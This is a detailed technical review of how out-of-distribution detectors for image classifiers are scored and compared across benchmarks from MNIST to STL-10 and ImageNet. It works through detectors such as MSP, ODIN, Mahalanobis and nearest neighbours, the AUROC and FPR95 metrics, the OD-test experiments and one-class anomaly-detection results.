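# How to evaluate out-of-distribution detectors across image benchmarks of differing complexity

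## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data, so that a person or a fallback system can handle them instead. Image classifiers need one because their list of classes is fixed. A network trained to read handwritten digits can only output 0 to 9, so it will label a photograph of a cat as a digit, often with high probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested a digit classifier on black-and-white copies of small photographs of animals and vehicles, including cats. The classifier gave its chosen digit an average probability of 87% on these images and 91% on random noise.

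Researchers test a detector by checking how well it distinguishes images from the same source as the training data from images from elsewhere. The result depends heavily on which images they pick. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) found that simple detectors did about as well as deep ones on small images, so it is unclear how much a good score on small images means.

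### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and the kinds of shift

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. For an image $X$ with class $Y$, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift between sources. Semantic shift is a change in $P(Y)$, meaning that new classes appear (the images then change too). Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ alone, meaning that the same classes look different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the examples of a bicycle, which is a semantic shift for a system with no bicycle category, and familiar objects seen at night, which are a covariate shift.

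Most work on out-of-distribution detection tries to detect semantic shift, where an image belongs to a class the classifier wasn't trained on. The classifier has no correct label for such an image, but it should still recognize a class it knows when only the appearance changes, as in a blurry photo of a dog. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious system might reject anything that differs from its training data. In practice, switching from one dataset to another usually changes both the classes and the appearance of the images.

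OOD data are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the ID data and far-OOD if they plainly differ. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the benchmark suite *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts other collections of object photographs as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD.

### The basic detectors

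A detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. In some papers a higher score means more OOD, and in others it means less. Every formula below uses the first convention, so the detector flags $x$ as OOD when $s(x) > \lambda$.

The older detectors need no classifier. The nearest-neighbour rule uses the distance to the $k$-th closest training image $x_{(k)}$:

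$$s(x) = \lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

An image far from everything in the training set may be out-of-distribution. Measuring the distance to its $k$-th nearest training image, rather than the nearest, prevents one odd training image from making every image near it look in-distribution.

Kernel density estimation puts a small bump of width $h$ on each of the $n$ training images and adds up the bumps at $x$. With a Gaussian bump, and leaving out a constant factor,

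$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

A low total means that $x$ lies where training data are sparse. This is hard to estimate accurately for images. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and even a tiny image has hundreds.

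The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) skips the density and learns only a boundary around the data. It takes a kernel $k(x_i, x)$, a measure of similarity between two images, and learns an offset $\rho$ and non-negative weights $\alpha_i$, many of them zero:

$$s(x) = \rho - \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x)$$

An input counts as an outlier when its weighted similarity to the selected training images falls below the threshold $\rho$. The parameter $\nu$ caps the share of training images that can count as outliers.

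An autoencoder is a network with two halves. An encoder $e$ compresses the image and a decoder $d$ rebuilds it, and the score is the rebuilding error:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - d(e(x)) \rVert^2$$

A network that has learned to compress only digits should reconstruct a cat badly, but Ruff and colleagues list good reconstruction of anomalies among the known faults of this approach.

Post-hoc detectors attach to an already trained classifier without retraining it. Let $f_c(x)$ be the classifier's raw output for class $c$, known as a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, here with a temperature $T$ that is normally 1:

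$$p_c(x;T) = \frac{\exp(f_c(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x)/T)}$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is

$$s(x) = -\max_c\, p_c(x;1)$$

Classifiers tend to give unfamiliar images a lower top probability than familiar ones. The photographs fit this pattern despite their 87% average, because only the comparison with digits matters, and real digits mostly got higher values. A randomly chosen digit had a higher top probability than a randomly chosen photograph about 95% of the time.

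Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, widened that gap with a method called ODIN. It raises the temperature and nudges every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the top probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log \max_c p_c(x;T)\right), \qquad s(x) = -\max_c\, p_c(\tilde{x};T)$$

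The nudge tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. In one test, they set $T$ to 1000 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.0012. They chose both constants using 1,000 images held out from the OOD dataset they tested on, so the detector had an advantage it would lack in use.

The Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, works in feature space, the space of vectors $\phi(x)$ that the trained network computes from images, usually at its last layer before the class outputs. With $\mu_c$ the mean feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ one covariance matrix shared by all classes,

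$$s(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class centre, with each direction rescaled by how much the training data spread along it. Several detectors share the name. Lee and colleagues also perturb the input image slightly, as ODIN does, and combine scores from several layers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, house numbers as the OOD data, and the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the plain formula flagged 54.5% of the OOD images and the full version flagged 96.4%. A newer variant first scales every feature vector to unit length. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) starts from this variant.

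None of these post-hoc scores directly measures whether an input came from a different source, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. MSP measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to assign, and the Mahalanobis score measures whether the features are unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network only on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training did not reward features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score ranked a dog as more OOD than an ID image in only 53.7% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

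### Two meanings of "simple"

A detector can be simple in its scoring rule or in the representation the rule is applied to. Nearest neighbours on raw pixels is simple in both respects. Nearest neighbours on the features of a deep network uses the same short formula, but the vectors it compares are the product of extensive training.

The difference matters because pixel distance is a poor measure of what an image shows. Ruff and colleagues note that a dog can be closer in pixels to a cat with similar fur than various breeds of cat are to one another. Deep features can fix this, but not automatically. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found that neighbour distance on a standard classifier's features performed poorly until they scaled the vectors to unit length. They then trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 in two ways, again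 setting the threshold to accept 95% of ID images. Averaged over five OOD datasets, the neighbour rule wrongly accepted 29.2% of OOD images after ordinary classifier training and 11.1% after contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. The whole improvement came from the representation, since the scoring rule was the same.

The claim that nearest neighbours do as well as deep methods has two meanings, depending on the input. It suggests that the test needs no learned features if the neighbour rule runs on pixels, but only that a simple rule is enough once a network has learned the features if it runs on deep features. Shafaei and colleagues ran neighbour rules on both pixels and representations learned by autoencoders, so the two claims can be assessed separately.

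### The datasets

Most of the ID data in this field comes from six image collections. The sizes of the first five are from Shafaei and colleagues, and the ImageNet-1K counts are from *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026).

| Dataset | Content | Image size in pixels | Numbers per image | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 28×28 | 784 | 10 | 70,000 |
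| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32×32 | 3,072 | 10 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | everyday objects and animals | 32×32 | 3,072 | 100 | 60,000 |
| TinyImageNet | reduced ImageNet photographs | 64×64 | 12,288 | 200 | 110,000 |
| STL-10 | animals and vehicles | 96×96 | 27,648 | 10 | 13,000 |
| ImageNet-1K | photographs of many kinds | varies; 224×224 crops are usual | 150,528 per crop | 1,000 | 1,431,167 |

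FashionMNIST (28×28 grey pictures of clothing) and SVHN (32×32 colour crops of street house numbers) are two more small datasets that are used very often. The small image benchmarks are tests built on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and the CIFAR sets. Krumpl and colleagues point out that the standard datasets were meant for image classification, not OOD detection.

A detection problem can be hard because the images are large, the ID data are varied, or the OOD data are close to the ID data. Image size and variety both increase from MNIST to ImageNet-1K, so a drop in performance between them can't be attributed to either factor alone. Training set size is another factor. STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, but STL-10 has only 5,000 training images to CIFAR-10's 50,000, which is a disadvantage for any detection rule that relies on nearby training examples.

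Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 is cleaner, since only the classes change. Liang and colleagues tested MSP on both with the same type of network and the same OOD images, cropped from TinyImageNet. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, MSP wrongly accepted 34.7% of the OOD images when CIFAR-10 was the ID set and 67.8% when CIFAR-100 was. CIFAR-100's greater variety may not explain the whole difference, because its classifier was also much less accurate, with a test error of 22.4% against 4.8% for CIFAR-10.

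### AUROC and FPR95

The most common summary of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags against the share of ID inputs it flags as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input.

Suppose three ID images score 2, 3 and 6, and three OOD images score 4, 7 and 9. AUROC is the fraction of the nine ID–OOD pairs in which the OOD image scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The OOD image at 4 scores higher than two of the ID images, and the OOD images at 7 and 9 each score higher than all three, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%.

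This calculation uses only the order of the scores, so squaring all six would not change the result. It also uses no threshold, although anyone who installs a detector has to choose one. *Beyond AUROC & Co. for Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance* (Humblot-Renaux et al.) criticises the usual metrics for taking so little account of this choice.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts at a single threshold $\lambda$, set so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower values are better. FPR99 is the same quantity at a threshold that accepts 99% of ID inputs. This stricter requirement suits systems where wrongly rejecting ID inputs is a serious problem.

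A detector can have a high AUROC and a terrible FPR95. Suppose it scores 100 digits and 100 photographs. Ninety of the digits get the lowest scores, all the photographs come next, and ten badly written digits score highest. Each photograph scores higher than 90 of the 100 digits, so AUROC is 90%. But to accept 95 digits, the threshold has to be above every photograph's score, so FPR95 is 100%. If only four digits are badly written, AUROC rises to 96% and FPR95 falls to zero, but FPR99 is still 100%, because accepting 99 digits means accepting three of the bad ones and every photograph below them.

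Real results are less extreme but show the same thing. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sun and colleagues, MSP reached an AUROC of 91.3% against SVHN but wrongly accepted 59.7% of the house-number images at the 95% threshold. The two metrics can also rank detectors differently. With ordinary classifier training, the Mahalanobis detector had a better average FPR95 than MSP over the five OOD datasets (37.9% versus 57.7%) but a worse average AUROC (86.5% versus 90.9%).

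Comparing published FPR95 figures also requires checking which class each paper calls positive and which class it uses to set the threshold. Liang et al., Lee et al. and Sun et al. treat ID as positive, which gives the definition above. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on OOD detection in graph data, defines FPR95 as the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, calls OOD positive but still sets the threshold so that 95% of ID data is correctly classified. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, but FPR95 can change. Under the definition in *What Information Matters?*, the detector in the example with ten badly written digits catches 95 of the 100 photographs while wrongly flagging only those ten digits, so its FPR95 is 10% instead of 100%.

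From here on, FPR95 and FPR99 mean the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% or 99% of ID inputs. Some papers, including one by Lee and colleagues, instead report the share of OOD inputs flagged at the 95% threshold. Subtracting that share from 100% gives FPR95.

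## The OD-test experiments: simple and deep detectors from MNIST to STL-10

By 2018 researchers had proposed several OOD detectors for deep networks and tested them mostly on MNIST, SVHN and the CIFAR datasets. They often tuned a detector on images from the same outlier dataset they then tested it on. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argued that this makes detectors look too good, because nobody can collect in advance the outliers that a deployed system will meet. In *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, an early version of their 2019 paper, they proposed OD-test, an evaluation that tunes a detector on one outlier dataset and tests it on another.

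They also considered replacing the detector with an extra "none of the above" class in the classifier. It is unclear what belongs in such a class, no finite collection of images covers it, and a network that did cover it would have to be far more complex. A detector tuned on a collection of outliers has a milder form of the same problem.

### The procedure

OD-test uses three datasets at a time: an ID dataset $D_s$, an outlier dataset $D_v$ for tuning, and a different outlier dataset $D_t$ for testing.

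1. Split $D_s$ into training, validation and test parts, and fit the method on the training part. For MSP this means training a classifier. The result is a family of possible reject rules, which for MSP differ only in their threshold.
2. Choose the rule that best separates the validation part of $D_s$ from $D_v$.
3. Keep that rule fixed and measure its accuracy on the test part of $D_s$ mixed with $D_t$.
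4. Repeat for every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

A two-dataset evaluation is the same except that $D_t$ and $D_v$ are one dataset. Shafaei and colleagues trimmed the data so that ID and OOD images were equally numerous, which makes accuracy the average of two shares:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of ID accepted} + \text{share of OOD flagged}\right)$$

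Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The OD-test experiments use accuracy rather than AUROC or FPR95 because it is easy to average over many experiments and requires a fixed threshold for every method.

MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and STL-10 each served as $D_s$. The outliers came from the same six datasets, plus NotMNIST (28×28 pictures of letters in many typefaces) and two kinds of random noise. Shafaei and colleagues resized the outliers to match the ID images and removed classes that appeared in both datasets, such as the nine that CIFAR-100 shares with TinyImageNet.

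That left 46 pairs of datasets and 308 triplets. Both counts are consistent with four ID datasets having eight outlier datasets each and the other two having seven, since $4\times8+2\times7=46$ and $4\times8\times7+2\times7\times6=308$. The excluded pairing was probably CIFAR-10 with STL-10, which share nine of their ten classes. The experiments ran 34 detector variants on the triplets, for 10,472 tests, and 22 variants on the pairs, for 1,012.

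### What each detector learned from the outliers

The methods differed a great deal in how much they could learn from the tuning outliers.

| Method | What it reads | What it learns from the tuning outliers |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | the classifier's top probability | a threshold |
| ODIN | the top probability after the pixel nudge | a threshold, the temperature and the size of the nudge |
| SVM on logits | all the classifier's raw outputs | a linear boundary |
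| OpenMax | recalibrated outputs with an added "unknown" class | a linear boundary |
| MC-Dropout | disagreement over seven passes, each with random units switched off | a threshold |
| Deep ensemble | the averaged prediction of five networks | a threshold |
| Nearest neighbours | distances to training images, in raw pixels or autoencoder codes | a weight for each distance and a threshold |
| Autoencoder | the rebuilding error | a centre and a threshold |
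| PixelCNN++ | the probability that a generative model assigns to the pixels | a threshold |
| Binary classifier | raw pixels | every weight in the network |

The detectors that read a classifier all used the same trained networks, built on two standard designs called VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

Two of the simple detectors were less simple than their names suggest. The neighbour rule sorted the distances $d_1(x) \le \dots \le d_K(x)$ from an image to its $K$ nearest training images and used a linear SVM to weight them:

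$$s(x) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, d_k(x)$$

Equal positive weights give the ordinary rule, a threshold on the average distance. But the formula also allows negative weights, so tuning could produce a rule that flags images that are unusually close to the training data.

The autoencoder's score was $s(x) = (e_x - \mu)^2$, where $e_x$ is the reconstruction error and $\mu$ is a centre chosen during tuning. Suppose digits have errors near 0.10, noise has an error of 0.50 and a nearly blank picture has an error of 0.02. A threshold on the error alone can catch the noise but will accept the blank picture, because its error is lower than the digits'. With a centre of 0.10, a small enough threshold on the score catches both. Shafaei and colleagues found that this change improved accuracy, so their autoencoder results don't show how well a threshold on the error alone works.

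Every method therefore used outlier data, at least to set its threshold. Shafaei and colleagues also described a procedure for detectors that need no outliers, but tested no such detectors. In practice, a user can set the threshold from ID data alone, for instance by choosing one that accepts 95% of ID images.

### The classifier that fell to 68%

The binary classifier was included to show what a two-dataset evaluation can miss. It is an ordinary network trained to distinguish ID images from the tuning outliers, which it did almost perfectly after a few passes through the data. Its average accuracy on a third dataset was only 68% with either network design.

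Many combinations of the two shares average to 68%. For example, the classifier could have accepted 95% of ID images and flagged only 41% of the new outliers. The drop in accuracy must have come mainly from the outliers, since the ID test images came from the same source as the ID training images. A network can learn to separate digits from random noise by looking for speckle, which doesn't help it flag pictures of clothing.

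Nobody proposed this classifier as a detector, and the other methods had far fewer settings to overfit. But even a single threshold can fail when the outliers change. Suppose all ID images score between 0 and 1 and the tuning outliers are noise images that score 10. Any threshold between 1 and 10 separates them perfectly, so tuning might set it at 5.5. If the test outliers score 3, the detector accepts all of them. Its accuracy is 50%, even though its AUROC is 100% because every outlier scores higher than every ID image.

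Low accuracy on OD-test can mean that the scores for in-distribution and out-of-distribution images overlap, or that the scores separate them well but the threshold is misplaced. About a quarter of the triplets used random noise for tuning, so misplaced thresholds are a real possibility. The published averages do not distinguish between the two causes.

In a summary of the 2019 paper, Shafaei and colleagues warned that a two-dataset evaluation can also be misleading about which method is best, and recommended OD-test for future work.

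### Results by ID dataset

A rule based on the distance to the single nearest training image, measured in raw pixels, had higher average accuracy across all 308 triplets than MSP and the deep ensemble. Using more neighbours made little difference, and replacing the pixels with codes learned by an autoencoder made the results worse. When the training images fit in a graphics card's memory, even a naive search for the nearest one could take less time than running one of the larger classifiers.

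Accuracy varied widely between datasets, which the average does not show. On small images, the pixel-neighbour rule did as well as the other methods or better, and its accuracy was relatively high for images with 784 values, the size used in MNIST and FashionMNIST. On TinyImageNet and STL-10, its accuracy was close to chance. The autoencoder was almost perfect on MNIST but got worse quickly on more complex datasets.

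ODIN was consistently the best method on the larger images, but its average accuracy on them was below 80%. Shafaei and colleagues reported averages of roughly 60% to 78% in these harder settings. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images flags 61% of outliers at 78% accuracy and 25% at 60% accuracy.

MC-Dropout and the deep ensemble, which are designed to measure a network's uncertainty, were both less accurate than a simpler rule, the linear SVM on the logits of one ordinary classifier. MC-Dropout also beat the ensemble, although it needs one trained network instead of five. The ensemble's networks had been trained partly on adversarial images, which are altered to fool a classifier, and Shafaei and colleagues suspected that this had hurt the ensemble's performance.

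PixelCNN++ was the most surprising failure. It learns to predict each pixel from the ones before it, which gives a probability for the whole image, and in some settings thresholding that probability did worse than guessing. Poor training is an unlikely explanation, because on CIFAR-10 the model needed 2.98 bits to encode each colour value, close to the 2.92 that its inventors had reported as a record. Running it on full-size TinyImageNet and STL-10 images took too much computation, so Shafaei and colleagues shrank them to 32 pixels wide. Tests with the autoencoder suggested that this gave PixelCNN++ an easier task than the other methods had.

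The autoencoder beat PixelCNN++ on every dataset, but the comparison was uneven. The autoencoder could flag images whose error was too low, whereas PixelCNN++ had a one-sided threshold and could not flag outliers to which it assigned too high a probability. Later work on likelihood models showed that such outliers are common.

Shafaei and colleagues also reported that a more accurate image classifier did not make a better detector. MSP, ODIN and the SVM on logits all did better on average with VGG-16 than with ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 had the higher average classification accuracy, 95.1% against 91.8%. However, they measured those accuracies on the training part of each dataset, and the networks had learned from four-fifths of those images. Nearly all of the accuracy gap also comes from TinyImageNet, where ResNet-50 scored 89.6% and VGG-16 scored 69.7%. The result shows that the choice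 of network matters, but it is weak evidence on whether better classification of new images helps detection.

### Image size against variety

Two comparisons in the data help to separate the effect of image size from that of variety.

Only the classes change between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, yet accuracy dropped significantly for every method except pixel neighbours, and the problem became about as hard as on the datasets with larger images. Shafaei and colleagues concluded that the number of classes, which they used as a stand-in for variety, affected accuracy more than image size did.

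Part of this drop may come from the classifier. MSP and ODIN depend on one class getting a high probability, which is harder with 100 classes. Each class also has a tenth as many training images, 400 instead of 4,000. The pixel-neighbour rule uses no class labels, which may be why it held steady. But the autoencoder uses no labels either, so a weaker classifier can't explain the whole pattern.

In the other comparison, the pixel-neighbour detector did better on STL-10 than on TinyImageNet, even though two differences should have made STL-10 harder. STL-10 images have 2.25 times as many pixel values, and the detector had only 5,000 training images to search instead of 100,000. Shafaei and colleagues suggested that TinyImageNet's greater variety, with 200 classes against 10, outweighed these differences.

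Resizing is another possible cause, which they did not test. When STL-10 was the ID dataset, every outlier photograph or drawing had to be enlarged to 96×96 pixels, and a CIFAR image becomes blurry at three times its original width. A detector could identify such outliers by the blur alone. When TinyImageNet was the ID dataset, outliers needed less enlarging, and those from STL-10 had to be shrunk.

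Neither comparison isolates variety completely, though their results agree. Both also cover a narrow range of image sizes. An STL-10 image has less than a fifth as many pixels as a standard ImageNet crop, so OD-test cannot show how the detectors perform at the sizes most modern classifiers use. Its results support the conclusion that none of the methods was reliable on benchmark photographs of 64×64 and 96×96 pixels. This is narrower than the conclusion in Shafaei's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Pragmatic investigations of applied deep learning in computer vision applications*, that none could reliably certify a prediction "on real-world problems".

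### A rerun with a detector that needs no tuning

If tuning on the wrong outliers is the problem, a detector with nothing to tune should avoid it. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, built one and ran it through a modified OD-test. They replaced the last layer of a classifier with one that compares directions. Each class $c$ has a weight vector $w_c$, and the network computes the cosine of the angle between that vector and the image's features $\phi(x)$:

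$$\cos\theta_c = \frac{w_c^\top \phi(x)}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert \phi(x)\rVert}, \qquad s(x) = -\max_c \cos\theta_c$$

The detector labels an image OOD if its features point away from every class vector. During training, the network multiplies the cosines between the features and the class vectors by a scale that it also predicts from the features, then applies the softmax function and the ordinary classification loss. The new layer slightly reduced classification accuracy. The classifier has to be retrained with this layer, so the method is not a post-hoc detector.

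They used only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data, added more outlier datasets and measured AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold, so MSP has nothing to tune, and changing the tuning dataset can hurt ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector only through their other settings.

The table gives AUROC values, in percent, from the *Supplementary Material to “Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity”* for a DenseNet, another standard network design, with standard deviations in brackets. Food-101 is a collection of photographs of dishes.

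| ID data | OOD data | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet crops | 93.3 (0.9) | 96.0 (1.6) | 90.2 (11.5) | 98.7 (0.2) |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.3 (2.5) | 89.8 (5.1) | 82.9 (27.9) | 99.1 (0.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | Food-101 | 89.9 (0.4) | 87.4 (4.9) | 73.1 (8.7) | 94.0 (0.5) |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet crops | 79.3 (4.1) | 86.5 (4.9) | 71.8 (23.3) | 97.3 (0.5) |
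| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4 (2.8) | 80.2 (5.9) | 68.9 (29.7) | 96.9 (0.8) |
| CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | 84.4 (0.5) | 83.9 (5.6) | 62.7 (10.6) | 90.8 (0.5) |

The Mahalanobis detector's results varied greatly. Retraining the network is the only source of variation in MSP's results, and that variation is small, so most of the Mahalanobis variation must come from the choice of tuning dataset. ODIN varied less, but tuning didn't always help. With a different network, a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN had a lower AUROC than MSP on four of the twelve outlier datasets.

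The same experiments show roughly how much a two-dataset evaluation overstates a real detector's performance. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and one set of TinyImageNet crops as the outliers, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 94.5% when tuned on the outliers it was tested on, and 86.4% when tuned on others. ODIN's AUROC fell from 98.8% to 98.3%. ODIN uses the outliers to set two constants, while the Mahalanobis detector also uses them to learn how to weight several layers of the network. These results cover a single pair of datasets, but they are consistent with the collapse of the binary classifier, which relied entirely on the outliers.

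Lee and colleagues had suggested tuning the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial versions of ID images instead of an outlier dataset. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, this gave a higher AUROC on nearly every outlier dataset than tuning on other outliers did. On SVHN, for example, AUROC rose from 68.9% to 93.2%. Techapanurak and colleagues still considered the method unstable because it reached only 72.5% on Food-101. They suspected that it works only when the adversarial images happen to resemble the real outliers.

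The rerun is consistent with the earlier finding about variety. MSP's AUROC on the TinyImageNet crops fell by 14 points when the ID data changed from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. The cosine detector's AUROC fell by only 1.4 points on the same images, so much of the drop depends on the detector and how its network was trained. Outliers that are plainly different from the ID data are not always easy to detect either. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, MSP had an AUROC of only 53.7% on Gaussian noise, barely better than guessing, while the cosine detector had 99.7%.

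Techapanurak and colleagues chose several details of the cosine detector's design, including the predicted scale and the single output layer, by seeing what worked best. If they judged this on the same outlier datasets that show the detector in the lead, those datasets influenced its design, even though it has no settings left to tune. They also resized every outlier to 32×32 pixels, so their results do not show whether the detector avoids the failures that Shafaei and colleagues found on larger images.

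They also found a flaw in the test data. The cropped TinyImageNet images that many researchers had downloaded from the ODIN project had a black frame two pixels wide, which no CIFAR image has. They removed the frame for their main results, shown in the table. The frame could change which detector looked better. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, MSP had an AUROC of 83.7% on the framed images, and the Mahalanobis detector, tuned on adversarial images, had 79.8%. Without the frame, MSP fell to 79.3% and the Mahalanobis detector rose to 92.7%.

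### Detectors missing from OD-test

The claim that simple detectors match deep ones on small images depends on which deep ones were compared. Shafaei and colleagues used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which date from 2014 and 2015, and trained them only on the benchmark datasets. For STL-10, that meant about 4,000 images plus mirrored copies. Networks pretrained on a much larger dataset might have produced better detectors, especially for the bigger images.

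They also did not run any detector on a classifier's features. Their list does not include the Mahalanobis detector, which was new in 2018, and the only learned features they used for nearest neighbours were autoencoder codes. They did suggest that a better representation might let the nearest-neighbour rule work on larger images, and Sun and colleagues later got good results with the features of trained classifiers. The near-chance accuracy of nearest neighbours computed on pixels for TinyImageNet and STL-10 therefore does not rule out using the rule with other features.

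OD-test also omits kernel methods. Shafaei and colleagues described the one-class SVM in their review of older work but did not evaluate it, and their released code contains neither a one-class SVM nor kernel density estimation. The SVMs in OD-test are linear classifiers that learn from labelled outliers, whereas a one-class SVM learns from ID images alone. OD-test supports the claim about simple detectors for nearest neighbours on small images and for autoencoders on MNIST, but it provides no evidence about kernel methods.

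## One-class tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10: kernels and autoencoders against deep networks

Researchers in the related field of anomaly detection have tested kernel methods on small images. Their usual test treats one class of a labelled dataset, such as the frogs in CIFAR-10, as in-distribution, or "normal", and every other class as out-of-distribution.

### The protocol

1. Choose one class and train the detector on its training images alone, about 6,000 for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10.
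2. Score all 10,000 test images. Roughly 1,000 belong to the chosen class and 9,000 to the other nine.
3. Compute AUROC.
4. Repeat with each class in turn as the normal one, and average the ten results.

This avoids two problems of OD-test. All the images come from one collection and have the same size, so resizing cannot reveal which are outliers, and the detector trains without outliers. But the normal data are far less varied than a whole dataset, and AUROC does not test the choice of threshold. In their review, Ruff and colleagues add that other classes may represent real anomalies poorly, since the test may include no simple faults such as added noise.

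### Kernels against an early deep one-class network

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, used this protocol to test Deep SVDD, a network that learns to map normal images close to a fixed point $c$. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2, \qquad \text{with the score}\quad s(x)=\lVert \phi(x)-c\rVert^2$$

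A network could reach zero by sending every image to $c$, which would make the score useless. To prevent this, they removed the constant terms (biases) from every layer. They also started training from the encoder of an autoencoder.

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the ten classes and ten random seeds. The kernel methods use pixels compressed by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. AnoGAN is a generative network that generates the closest match it can find to an image and scores the image by the difference between the two.

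| Detector | Input | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | compressed pixels | 86.9 | 64.9 |
| One-class SVM | compressed pixels | 91.3 | 64.8 |
| Autoencoder | pixels | 89.7 | 59.4 |
| AnoGAN | pixels | 91.3 | 61.8 |
| Deep SVDD | features it learns from the normal class | 94.8 | 64.8 |

Deep SVDD was the best method on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it only tied with the kernel methods, and their scores were low. With birds as the normal class, kernel density estimation scored 50.1% and Deep SVDD 50.8%, both close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

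Despite the tie, results also differed between classes. Kernel density estimation beat every deep method on deer, frogs and trucks, with 74.9% on frogs against 67.7% for Deep SVDD. *Deep One-Class Classification* suggests this is because most truck pictures divide into street and sky, and the deer and frog pictures have similar colours overall. Deep SVDD did better on dogs and horses.

The one-class SVM had some advantage because its kernel width was tuned on a tenth of the test images. This cannot explain the tie on CIFAR-10, since kernel density estimation scored the same with a width selected from the training data alone.

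Deep SVDD's training may have added little. In *PANDA*, Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020) replaced it with whitening, a linear rescaling that gives the autoencoder's features equal spread in every direction. AUROC was 64.6% with whitening and 64.8% with Deep SVDD's training.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues excluded nearest-neighbour rules from the comparison because these rules have no training phase, so there is no score here for the detector that did so well on small images in OD-test.

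### The gap that self-supervised training opened

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, gave the network a different task. They made 72 versions of every normal image by combining flips, shifts and quarter-turns, and trained a classifier to recognise which transformation $T_j$ had produced each version. This is self-supervised training, since the labels cost nothing. A simplified form of their score, with higher values meaning more OOD, is

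$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{72}\sum_{j=1}^{72} p_j\big(T_j(x)\big)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct transformation. A classifier trained only on horses should recognise a rotated horse more reliably than a rotated ship.

An experiment with two digits shows when this works. AUROC was 95.7% with 3 as the normal digit, 8 as the outlier and a horizontal flip as the only transformation. It fell to 64.6% when the digits were swapped, because a flipped 8 still looks like an 8 and the network had little to learn. Replacing the flip with a sideways shift raised AUROC from 64.6% to 91.9%.

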